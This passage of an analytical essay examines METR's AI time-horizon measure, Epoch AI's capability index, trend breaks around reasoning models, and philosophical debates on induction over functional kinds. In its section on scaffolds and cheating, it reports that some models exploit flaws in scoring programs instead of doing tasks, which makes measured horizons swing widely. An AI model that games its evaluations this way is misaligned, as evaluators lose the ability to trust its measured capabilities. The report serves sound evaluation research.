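where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together from a table of published scores. Two systems need not have taken the same tests, as long as other systems link the tests they did take. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities into index points.

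Neither formula includes architecture, but their difficulty ratings come from different sources. METR rates a task by how long people take, so its ratings do not depend on which AI systems exist. The index estimates difficulty from the scores of AI systems, most of which are transformers, so D is mainly a benchmark's difficulty for transformers. If developers released many systems of another design, the estimated difficulties could change, and the transformers' index scores would change with them. Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of dependence as a reason for using human times, which let them calculate each system's horizon separately.

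### Which systems belong to the functional class?

Having a measurable task horizon is too loose a criterion for counting a system as continuous with present ones, because it excludes only systems that can't take the test. METR calculated a horizon for its human testers in the same way as for the models and got about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure too low, because the pay scheme rewarded testers who gave up early on hard tasks. The criterion would put these testers in the same class as GPT-2 and o3, although nobody would use the trend in model horizons to predict the horizons of future testers.

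METR does not restrict its data to systems that fall on the trend line, which would be circular, but selecting frontier models has a milder effect of the same kind. If a model counts as frontier only when it has a longer horizon than every earlier model, the series can never fall, whatever happens in AI research. The selection does not determine how steeply the line rises, which is what forecasters care about.

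A more defensible reading treats the next frontier system as another draw from the same series. The forecaster claims that the process that produced earlier record-holders is still running, with companies competing to release the most capable general-purpose system and spending more each year, and METR testing the results in the same way. If so, the next system should land about as close to the trend line as earlier ones did, and a large enough miss is evidence that the process has changed. Kwa and colleagues found o3 further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and took this as a hint that the trend had sped up.

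On this reading, System D, which has a new architecture and training objective, belongs to the class because a developer released it as a frontier system and METR tested it. D does not have to fall on the trend line to belong, and whether it does is a result of the test. But this reading assumes that progress continues at its old rate after the design changes, which a defender of structural criteria disputes. It also assumes that METR's test measures D in the same way as it measured the transformers.

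### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for that second assumption. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(success | ability, group) = P(success | ability)

A mathematics test full of long English word problems violates this condition because pupils who are still learning English are less likely to succeed than pupils who are equally good at mathematics but read English well. A gap in average marks is not enough to show a violation, since one group may be better at mathematics.

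For task horizon, the groups being compared are architectures, or systems with different training. Suppose a transformer has a horizon of 4 hours on coding tasks and 15 minutes on tasks that involve images, while system D has 15 minutes on coding and 4 hours on images. Let β be 1 throughout. If half the tasks of every length are coding tasks, each system completes half of the one-hour tasks, so both have a horizon of 60 minutes. If three quarters are coding tasks, the transformer's horizon is about 138 minutes and D's is about 26. Changing the mix of tasks creates an about fivefold gap even though both systems stay the same.

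METR's real suite heavily favors text-based tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain that most of the longer tasks need no vision because current systems are better with text, and that a system can do all of them by editing text in a command shell. In a follow-up, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. One of the main authors estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. LeCun's proposed world models might do well at tasks that METR's suite hardly contains.

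The suite's designers also chose its difficulty with current systems in mind. According to METR, they mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. A test needs some tasks that its subjects fail, but a benchmark that follows the progress of language models will measure them more finely than systems with other strengths.

### Shared strengths and weaknesses

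The best evidence for invariance is that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. Much of this correlation comes from task length, since the suite runs from one second to 30 hours and nearly every model does worse on the longest tasks. When the researchers compared how much better or worse each model did than task length predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.38.

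A correlation of 0.38 still means that the models share a good deal besides doing worse on long tasks. Some hour-long tasks are easy for nearly all of them, and others are hard for nearly all of them. This makes comparisons between these models fairer, because the suite's quirks affect them in similar ways. But nearly all the models are transformers trained on similar text, so the pattern may come from their shared architecture and training data rather than from the tasks. We can't tell from these correlations whether the same hour-long tasks would be easy for a new architecture.

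The pattern sometimes reverses when the comparison is with humans, who are outside the family. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, then scrambled the file names and removed the report's name from the question. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34 to 50 per cent. With the original wording, o1 had often searched for the name given in the question, which did not quite match the report's, and then guessed. With the vaguer wording, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a change that makes a task longer for people can make it easier for a machine.

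Difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily elsewhere. It is therefore much easier for a system to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

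Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer but not harder. If that explains the flat stretch, a system with a new design should show it too. But if the flat stretch reflects which tasks are easy for transformers, D could have a different curve, and the same number of minutes would then represent different levels of ability in the two families.

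Training can also give systems of the same architecture different horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours and on none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model in that skill for safety reasons, in which case its measured horizon partly reflected company policy.

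### Scaffolds, written reasoning and cheating

A model can't take METR's test without a scaffold, so a horizon always describes a model and a scaffold together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers try each new model on a separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold that suits it. This is a step towards neutrality, since a scaffold designed for one model may limit another's performance. GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to use the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on all the longer tasks.

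Switching scaffolds can change a model's measured horizon. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. Both models scored significantly better with the old setup, while the other three in the comparison showed no significant difference. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists as an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. It also describes comparisons between generations of models as contested. System D would probably start at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years building scaffolds for language models and have built none for systems like D.

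Models have much shorter horizons when they are not allowed to write out their reasoning before answering, and under that restriction the horizon has doubled only about once a year.

METR also has to account for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Software and human reviewers look for suspicious attempts, and the reviewers decide how to score them. The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. A system that never cheated would have the same horizon under every scoring rule, so the choice of rule can determine whether it ranks above or below GPT-5.6 Sol.

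### METR's caveats

Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors published a list of limitations on METR's site. The first concerns what a two-hour horizon measures, which is how long the tasks take a person and not, as is commonly thought, how long a system can work alone. The system usually finishes much sooner. An employer also cannot safely hand over every task below the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

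Estimates of individual horizons are also imprecise. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, was wider, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. A system can therefore appear to fit the trend partly because its confidence interval is wide enough to include the trend line.

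The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in a piece of METR's own software than the people who maintained it. The success rates of AI systems matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a horizon is closer to the work of a capable newcomer than to that of an experienced employee. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. This is a serious problem for working out what "four hours" means in an ordinary company, but it matters less for comparing models, because METR judges all of them against the same times.

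Unlike most real work, the tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource, and found that success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness, beyond what task length predicted. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, but no task scored above 8 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

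The November update tested some work of this harder kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These tasks may also differ in length, but a gap this wide makes it unlikely that one horizon describes even a single company's research work.

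### An infinite horizon

In their list of limitations, Kwa and colleagues also remark that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do whatever people can, would have an infinite horizon. They reason that if a system succeeds on at least half of all tasks that human experts can do, however long they are, then there is no length at which its success rate falls below 50 per cent. Such a system could still fail at many tasks, as long as it did not fail at most of the longer ones.

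The formula can't represent this with a finite h and a β above zero, because p then falls towards zero as t grows, so every system with a finite horizon must fail at nearly all tasks that are long enough. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can reach months, years or centuries, but never infinity. If someone builds AGI as defined here, the trend will have to bend upwards first. A forecaster who extends the straight line is therefore assuming that no system in the series will be AGI.

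Forecasters who expect a bend have little evidence about its size. METR's author notes that in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the setting for how fast growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR therefore had no data on whether a "three-year horizon" would mean three years of work with or without regular feedback from a manager.

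### Do shared errors leave the slope intact?

METR's main defence is that most of these problems do not affect the slope. Write c for the error in the logarithm of a measured horizon:

measured log h = true log h + c

If c is the same for every system, it shifts the whole line up or down without changing the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues show that such a shift has little effect on a long forecast. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they project a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would come 0.6 years later if all true horizons were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

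They have good reason to think that much of the error is shared, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and a suite with too many easy ones overstates every model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the defence. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although individual horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3.

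But some errors affect weak and strong models differently, and those change the slope. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with time estimates by human annotators. For models released in 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks, probably because the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take. METR's analysis counted each problem in the shortest category as 3.9 minutes, but contractors who tried four of them took 33 minutes on average. This error shortens the horizons of weak models, which depend on the easy problems, but barely affects those of strong models, so the trend line is too steep.

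METR's revision of its suite in January 2026 had a similar effect. With 228 tasks in place of 170, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which is still within the original confidence interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. No model's estimate changed by more than a factor of about 2.4. Still, the errors in the estimates for the three GPT models were not fully shared, even though the models are from the same family.

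METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised suite and estimated the others. A consistent mistake in those estimates would affect recent models most, and could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time, but couldn't check this with the public data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-based projections with data on real research tasks at OpenAI, and argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than the projections imply. If so, the gap between horizons on the benchmark and in real work is widening, and a constant c can't describe it.

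The defence is weakest for System D. It works for transformers to the extent that the suite's quirks change all their horizons by about the same factor, but nobody has shown that this factor would be the same for a system with a different architecture and objective. Suppose the best transformer has a horizon of 10 hours, and D appears a year later with a horizon that would be 34 hours on a fair test, which is on the 207-day doubling trend. If the suite understates D's horizon by a factor of four, D gets 8.5 hours and progress seems to have stopped. If it overstates D's horizon by the same factor, D gets 136 hours and the doubling time for that year seems to be 97 days.

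D's position on the line is therefore ambiguous. D may have the ability the trend predicts, or it may have much more or much less and be on the line only because of the tasks in the suite. We don't know how large such an error could be. A current model's horizon differs by a factor of 40 to 100 between software tasks and visual computer use. If a change of architecture distorted D's measured horizon by that much, the error would equal three to four years of progress at the 207-day rate.

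If D's successors are like D, the suite may misjudge all of them by the same factor. The slope within the new family would then be accurate, just as it is for transformers whose errors are shared. A forecaster would still need several D-like systems to estimate that slope. The forecaster also should not draw one line through both families, because the jump between them would look like a change in the rate of progress.

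Researchers could check for this problem before adding D to the chart by comparing its result on each task with those of transformers with about the same horizon, after allowing for task length. If D's unexpected successes and failures correlate with the transformers' about as strongly as the transformers' do with one another, the suite probably measures D with much the same errors. If the correlation is near zero, the equal horizons are averages over different sets of successes, and another selection of tasks could easily give D and the transformers different horizons. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly as testers add longer tasks. For D, such plots would need many tasks with lengths near its horizon and reliable human completion times, and these tasks cost METR the most to produce.

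## What happened to capability trends when training changed in 2024?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Their training objective and compute regime were new, but as far as outsiders can tell, they kept broadly the same transformer architecture as their predecessors. This makes them a real but milder version of System B. Researchers have scores for models from before and after the change, so we can check which criterion would have helped a forecaster more.

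The label "reasoning model" covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within a few months developers began using more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning in post-training, and had models write out their reasoning. We can't tell from the timing of the scores which of these changes had which effect.

### Advice for a forecaster in January 2024

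We can reconstruct how a forecaster in January 2024 would have predicted the task horizon of the best system in late 2025. METR had not yet introduced the measure, but it later tested models from those years.

A forecaster who uses a functional criterion extends the capability trend and ignores how developers will build the systems of 2025. A forecaster who groups systems by architecture makes the same prediction, because the leading models of 2025 are still transformers. We therefore can't use the events of 2024 to judge which criterion is better.

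A forecaster who groups systems by training objective or compute regime would extend a trend line only to models trained in the old way. When o1-preview appeared, this forecaster would have ended the old trend line and started a new one. This rule signals that the old trend may not apply to the new models, but it can't be used to predict whether they will improve faster or more slowly, and at first there are only one or two new models to judge from.

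### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI tested four metrics for a change in pace. It built the two indexes at the bottom of the table with the same kind of statistical model that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Metric | What it covers | End of the first fitting period | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50 per cent horizon, as a logarithm | Mainly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
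| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI compared eight curves for each metric. The simplest is a single straight line. The second is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which can differ in height and slope. The third is a line that can bend once, at whichever date fits best. The other five curve upwards to different degrees: a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

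A curve with more parameters usually fits past data better, even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early models only and measured its errors on later ones. It repeated this, adding one observation to the fitting period each time, until it had used all the data. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fitting period, but Epoch AI also measured errors on the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months. It prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

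On the three metrics where progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this was because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change in trend reliably.

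This is good evidence that the label helps, with two reservations. On each individual metric, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well without using any information about how developers trained the models. Epoch AI also chose its candidates in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. Testing on later models guards against overfitting, but it can't show that a forecaster in 2024 would have thought to split the data by this label rather than another.

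### How much faster?

In a follow-up with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning trend line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. If the non-reasoning line had continued to 9 June 2026, it would have reached about 144. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The difference is almost as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

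METR does not split its models by training method, but it reports doubling times for different starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Progress appears faster the later a forecaster starts the record. The doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, so growth before 2024 was slower than this figure implies. The figure also combines old and new measurements, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports almost the same doubling time for the period since 2023, 129 days.

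Grouping systems by a starting date is a poor substitute for grouping them by structure, because ordinary language models held the records for most of 2024 and METR's fastest rate includes them.

### Checking the old trend

A rough calculation shows how far the old trend would have missed. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes on the revised tasks. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 there were 32.4 months, or 4.6 doublings at one every seven months:

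3.5 × 2^(32.4/7) ≈ 86 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, 3.7 times as long.

However, this forecast depends heavily on GPT-4. METR's 95 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so the forecast could be anywhere from 40 to 170 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 170 minutes, so the two ranges just touch. GPT-4 may also have been unusually strong or weak for its date, which would make every forecast that starts from it too high or too low. The seven-month doubling time came from a record that included models from 2024 and early 2025, so nobody had that record in January 2024.

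A fairer test fits a line only to the five models released before 2024: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. Epoch AI lists METR's original horizon estimates for them, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* gives the release dates. A straight line through the logarithms of these horizons has a doubling time of about 220 days and reaches 82 minutes in November 2025. If we replace the two GPT-4 estimates with METR's revised ones, the doubling time becomes about 255 days and the forecast drops to 33 minutes.

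| Basis of the forecast | Forecast for November 2025 | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, doubling every seven months | 86 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Five models, original estimates | 82 minutes | 289 minutes |
| Five models, revised estimates for GPT-4 | 33 minutes | 320 minutes |

All three forecasts are too low, by a factor of between 3.5 and 10. But five data points are too few for a precise forecast two years ahead. The 95 per cent prediction interval around the 82-minute forecast runs from 9 minutes to about 12 hours, which includes the 289 minutes that METR measured. The interval around the 33-minute forecast runs from 6 minutes to 2.8 hours, which excludes the measured value. A careful forecaster in January 2024 would therefore have expected growth to continue, but would have been very unsure how fast.

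### The date of the break

An obvious objection to the label is that progress seems to have sped up in April 2024, too early to have been caused by a kind of model that first appeared that September. In an analysis of data to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to 17 models that had each held the highest ECI score. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1-preview was released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also puts the break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just under the paper's twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration.

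The evidence that the trend bent is reasonably strong. A bent line scored better than a straight one on two standard statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, and it did so in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of resampled datasets. The date of the bend is much less certain, partly because of how Epoch AI fitted the line.

Epoch AI required the two segments to meet at the bend, so the fitted line could not jump. Suppose the later analysis is right that ordinary models follow a slow line and reasoning models follow a faster, higher one. A continuous line can reach the higher level only by steepening before reasoning models appear. If we extend the fast line back before September 2024, it crosses the slow one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A break in April is therefore about what this method would find even if reasoning models caused the whole acceleration.

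Progress also seems to have sped up among non-reasoning models, which the method can't explain. In the data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the best model a year later, Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points ahead. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11.1 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine models in the non-reasoning group rises by nearly 11 points a year instead of 6, so the gap to 14 is much less impressive.

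How we read this depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 per cent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, ordinary models improved steadily and there was no flat year. If the estimate is right, GPT-4 was far above the trend when it was released, and later models were partly catching up. Alternatively, some developers may already have begun to use more reinforcement learning on models that did not write out long reasoning. The label would then mark the wrong boundary, but outsiders can't check this.

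METR's data fit the label better. Epoch AI puts the break in that series in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with an acceleration of 40 per cent. The horizons of ordinary models show no early surge. On the original tasks, they rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 29.6 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 196 days. Between o1-preview, at 22 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, the horizon doubled about every 118 days. These rates are rough because each comes from only two models. The jump was small on this measure, since o1-preview had a shorter horizon than an ordinary model released six weeks later.

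Some of the apparent speed-up in horizons may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability in that range can lengthen a horizon a lot. Leading models moved through the range in 2023 and 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So the flat stretch is unlikely to have produced all of the acceleration in METR's published numbers.

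### Few models and a narrow range of skills

The lines in Epoch AI's September analysis are based on only 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models. The labels are also coarse. Epoch AI listed seven early reasoning models by name, counted everything else released up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, and counted every later model as reasoning. From March 2025 onwards, the "structural" label therefore depends only on release date.

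For its April report, Epoch AI checked how much its ranking of the curves depended on single observations. It dropped them one at a time, or removed a tenth of the period in the versions with daily data, and counted a curve as one of the best if it ranked first in at least 5 per cent of these trials. This shows roughly which curves came close to ranking first, but it can't correct for having few models, most of them built by a few companies that learned from one another's methods.

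The three metrics on which progress sped up also mostly measure programming and mathematics. Developers worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. We would therefore expect the new training to help most on these tests. Skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly, so the acceleration may not apply to AI ability in general.

*TasteVal* (2026) measures something closer to judgement by comparing how well AI systems and human experts choose research experiments. It found a break in the trend for frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. All leading models were already reasoning models by then, so a forecaster who grouped models by whether they were reasoning models would have fitted a single trend across the break and missed it.

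### The S-curve model

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani also use the reasoning label but expect progress to slow down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argue that new technologies improve quickly at first and then level off, along an S-shaped curve. They give base models and reasoning training a curve each and multiply the two:

horizon = γ₁ × b(date) × (1 + γ₂ × r(date))

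Here b is the curve for base capabilities, r is the curve for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero. Both curves are logistic, like those METR uses for success rates, but they depend on release date instead of task length.

The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another passes its midpoint, and finally levels off. Capability growth could therefore look exponential for years because new techniques kept arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The paper's fit to 15 frontier models puts the midpoint for base capabilities in November 2024 and projects the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026.

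The fit gives the label surprisingly little support. Converted into typical errors in minutes, the paper's results are:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve, no label | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves, base and reasoning | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential, no label | 18 minutes |
| Two exponentials, base and reasoning | 54 minutes |

A single S-curve that ignores the training method fits best. The researchers warn that this comparison is unfair, because they tested the curves on the same models used to fit them, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error being compared. Measuring error in minutes also favours curves that fit the longest horizons, since a 5-minute miss counts the same for GPT-5, where it is trivial, as for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

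METR rejects S-curves for now because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. The researchers' single S-curve has its midpoint in June 2025, which they take as evidence that a slowdown may already have begun. They present their model as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a firm forecast, and acknowledge that their assumption that the two components multiply still needs testing.

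Results from newer models are evidence against the S-curves. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, and the best horizons on the original tasks were about 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the single curve should level off at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, starts at 5 hours. The two-part model follows METR's exponential closely until July 2026, but that exponential was also too low. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and doubling every seven months, it reaches only about two and a half hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Growth may still level off, but it would have to do so at a much higher point than the researchers estimated.

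### A forecast from June 2025

The label's practical value is easiest to see in a forecast made in mid-2025. By then, five reasoning models had set records on the ECI: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the best score a year later, on 9 June 2026. We can compare three straight-line forecasts using the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Models in the fit | Points per year | Forecast | Error |
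|---|---|---|---|
| All record-holders since GPT-4 | 11.9 | 157.5 | 5.0 too low |
| All record-holders since the start of 2024 | 18.0 | 166.9 | 4.4 too high |
| Record-holding reasoning models only | 14.4 | 162.6 | 0.1 too high |

The first line is too shallow because it averages the old and new rates, and the second is too steep because it includes the one-off jump in the yearly rate. The line for reasoning models has neither problem.

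Its near-perfect result is partly due to luck. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a new record-holder on that date runs from 158.9 to 166.9, so the three forecasts differ by about as much as individual models vary around the trend. These scores are also not exactly the ones available in June 2025, because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in.

In this one case, growth continued through a change of training objective and compute regime, as a forecaster using a functional criterion would have expected. A structural label still improved the estimate of the growth rate, but only after several reasoning models had scores. In September 2024, a forecaster could have used the label as a reason to distrust the old slope, but not to estimate the new one.

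## When does a class defined by function support induction?

The 2024 change apparently kept the transformer architecture, so it can't show how well a record carries over to systems that are built differently. Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem since the 1950s, using gemstones, money, pain and eyes as examples. They ask whether we can learn about some members of a class by studying others when all of them do the same thing but work in different ways.

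### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a perfect record does not by itself justify a prediction. Every emerald examined so far is green, and we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if we expect later emeralds to be grue, we have to expect the ones first examined after the date to be blue. The record fits both predictions equally well, so something other than the number of emeralds examined must make "green" projectible and "grue" not.

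Goodman answered that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in none. This describes our habits well enough, but it gives little guidance about a new classification, which has no such history.

### Fodor's defence of functional kinds

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) defended sciences that classify things by what they do. The "special sciences" are those other than physics, such as psychology and economics. Many philosophers of the time expected the laws of these sciences to reduce to laws of physics, which would require every class in economics to match a class in physics.

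Fodor's counterexample was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Philosophers use the term multiple realization when things of different physical make-up have the same functional property. An economist can ignore the list, because the truth of Gresham's law doesn't depend on what payments have in common physically.

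Fodor also explained how such a law can hold. Suppose that situations of type S lead to situations of type T. Physically, an S situation may be P₁, P₂ or P₃, and a T situation may be Q₁, Q₂ or Q₃. The law S → T then holds because three physical laws hold:

P₁ → Q₁  
P₂ → Q₂  
P₃ → Q₃

If a new sort of money appears with physical form P₄, and no physical law leads from P₄ to any of the Qs, then the economic law has an exception, although physics has none. Fodor counted this in favour of his account, since the laws of economics and psychology do have exceptions. Economists could avoid such exceptions by recognising a separate kind of money for every physical form, but they would then have no general law.

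Fodor did not think that every class supports laws. No science has laws about things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Joining two classes that support laws can also produce one that doesn't. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but Fodor denied that there is a further law about "sunlight on green plants or friction". This is awkward for him because money, described physically, also looks like a list of alternatives joined by "or". He replied that any two things share countless properties, however much they differ in structure, and that some of these properties may well support laws, but this leaves open which ones do.

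### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that Fodor could not have it both ways. If a class is a mixture of unlike physical things, it should be as useless for prediction as "sunlight or friction". Kim's main example is jade, and the argument runs like this:

1. Jade consists of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures.
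2. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims in one: jadeite is green, and nephrite is green.
3. Suppose we check the records and find that all the millions of green samples were jadeite.
4. The records then strongly support the claim about jadeite and tell us nothing about nephrite.
5. So a piece of green jade does not, simply as jade, give us reason to expect the next piece to be green.
6. Pain is related to the physical states that produce it in different creatures as jade is related to the two minerals.
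7. So pain, and any other functional kind with physically diverse members, is not projectible either.

Kim supports step 5 by showing what would follow if such mixed classes did project. Ned Block (1996) illustrates the point in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. In his hypothetical example, ibuprofen helped in all 50,000 recorded cases of rheumatoid arthritis. Each of these patients also has "arthritis or lupus". If that class were projectible, the cases would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, including people with lupus. But the data contain no lupus patients, and the same reasoning would "confirm" that ibuprofen helps with any other disease.

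One objection is that we can split any class in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet we can still learn about non-African emeralds by studying African ones. Kim answers that the word "or" is not a problem by itself. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that fix their colour, while we have no such assurance about jadeite and nephrite. This is a good answer, but we can apply the argument only if we already know which differences matter, a difficulty that John Venn's insurer also had.

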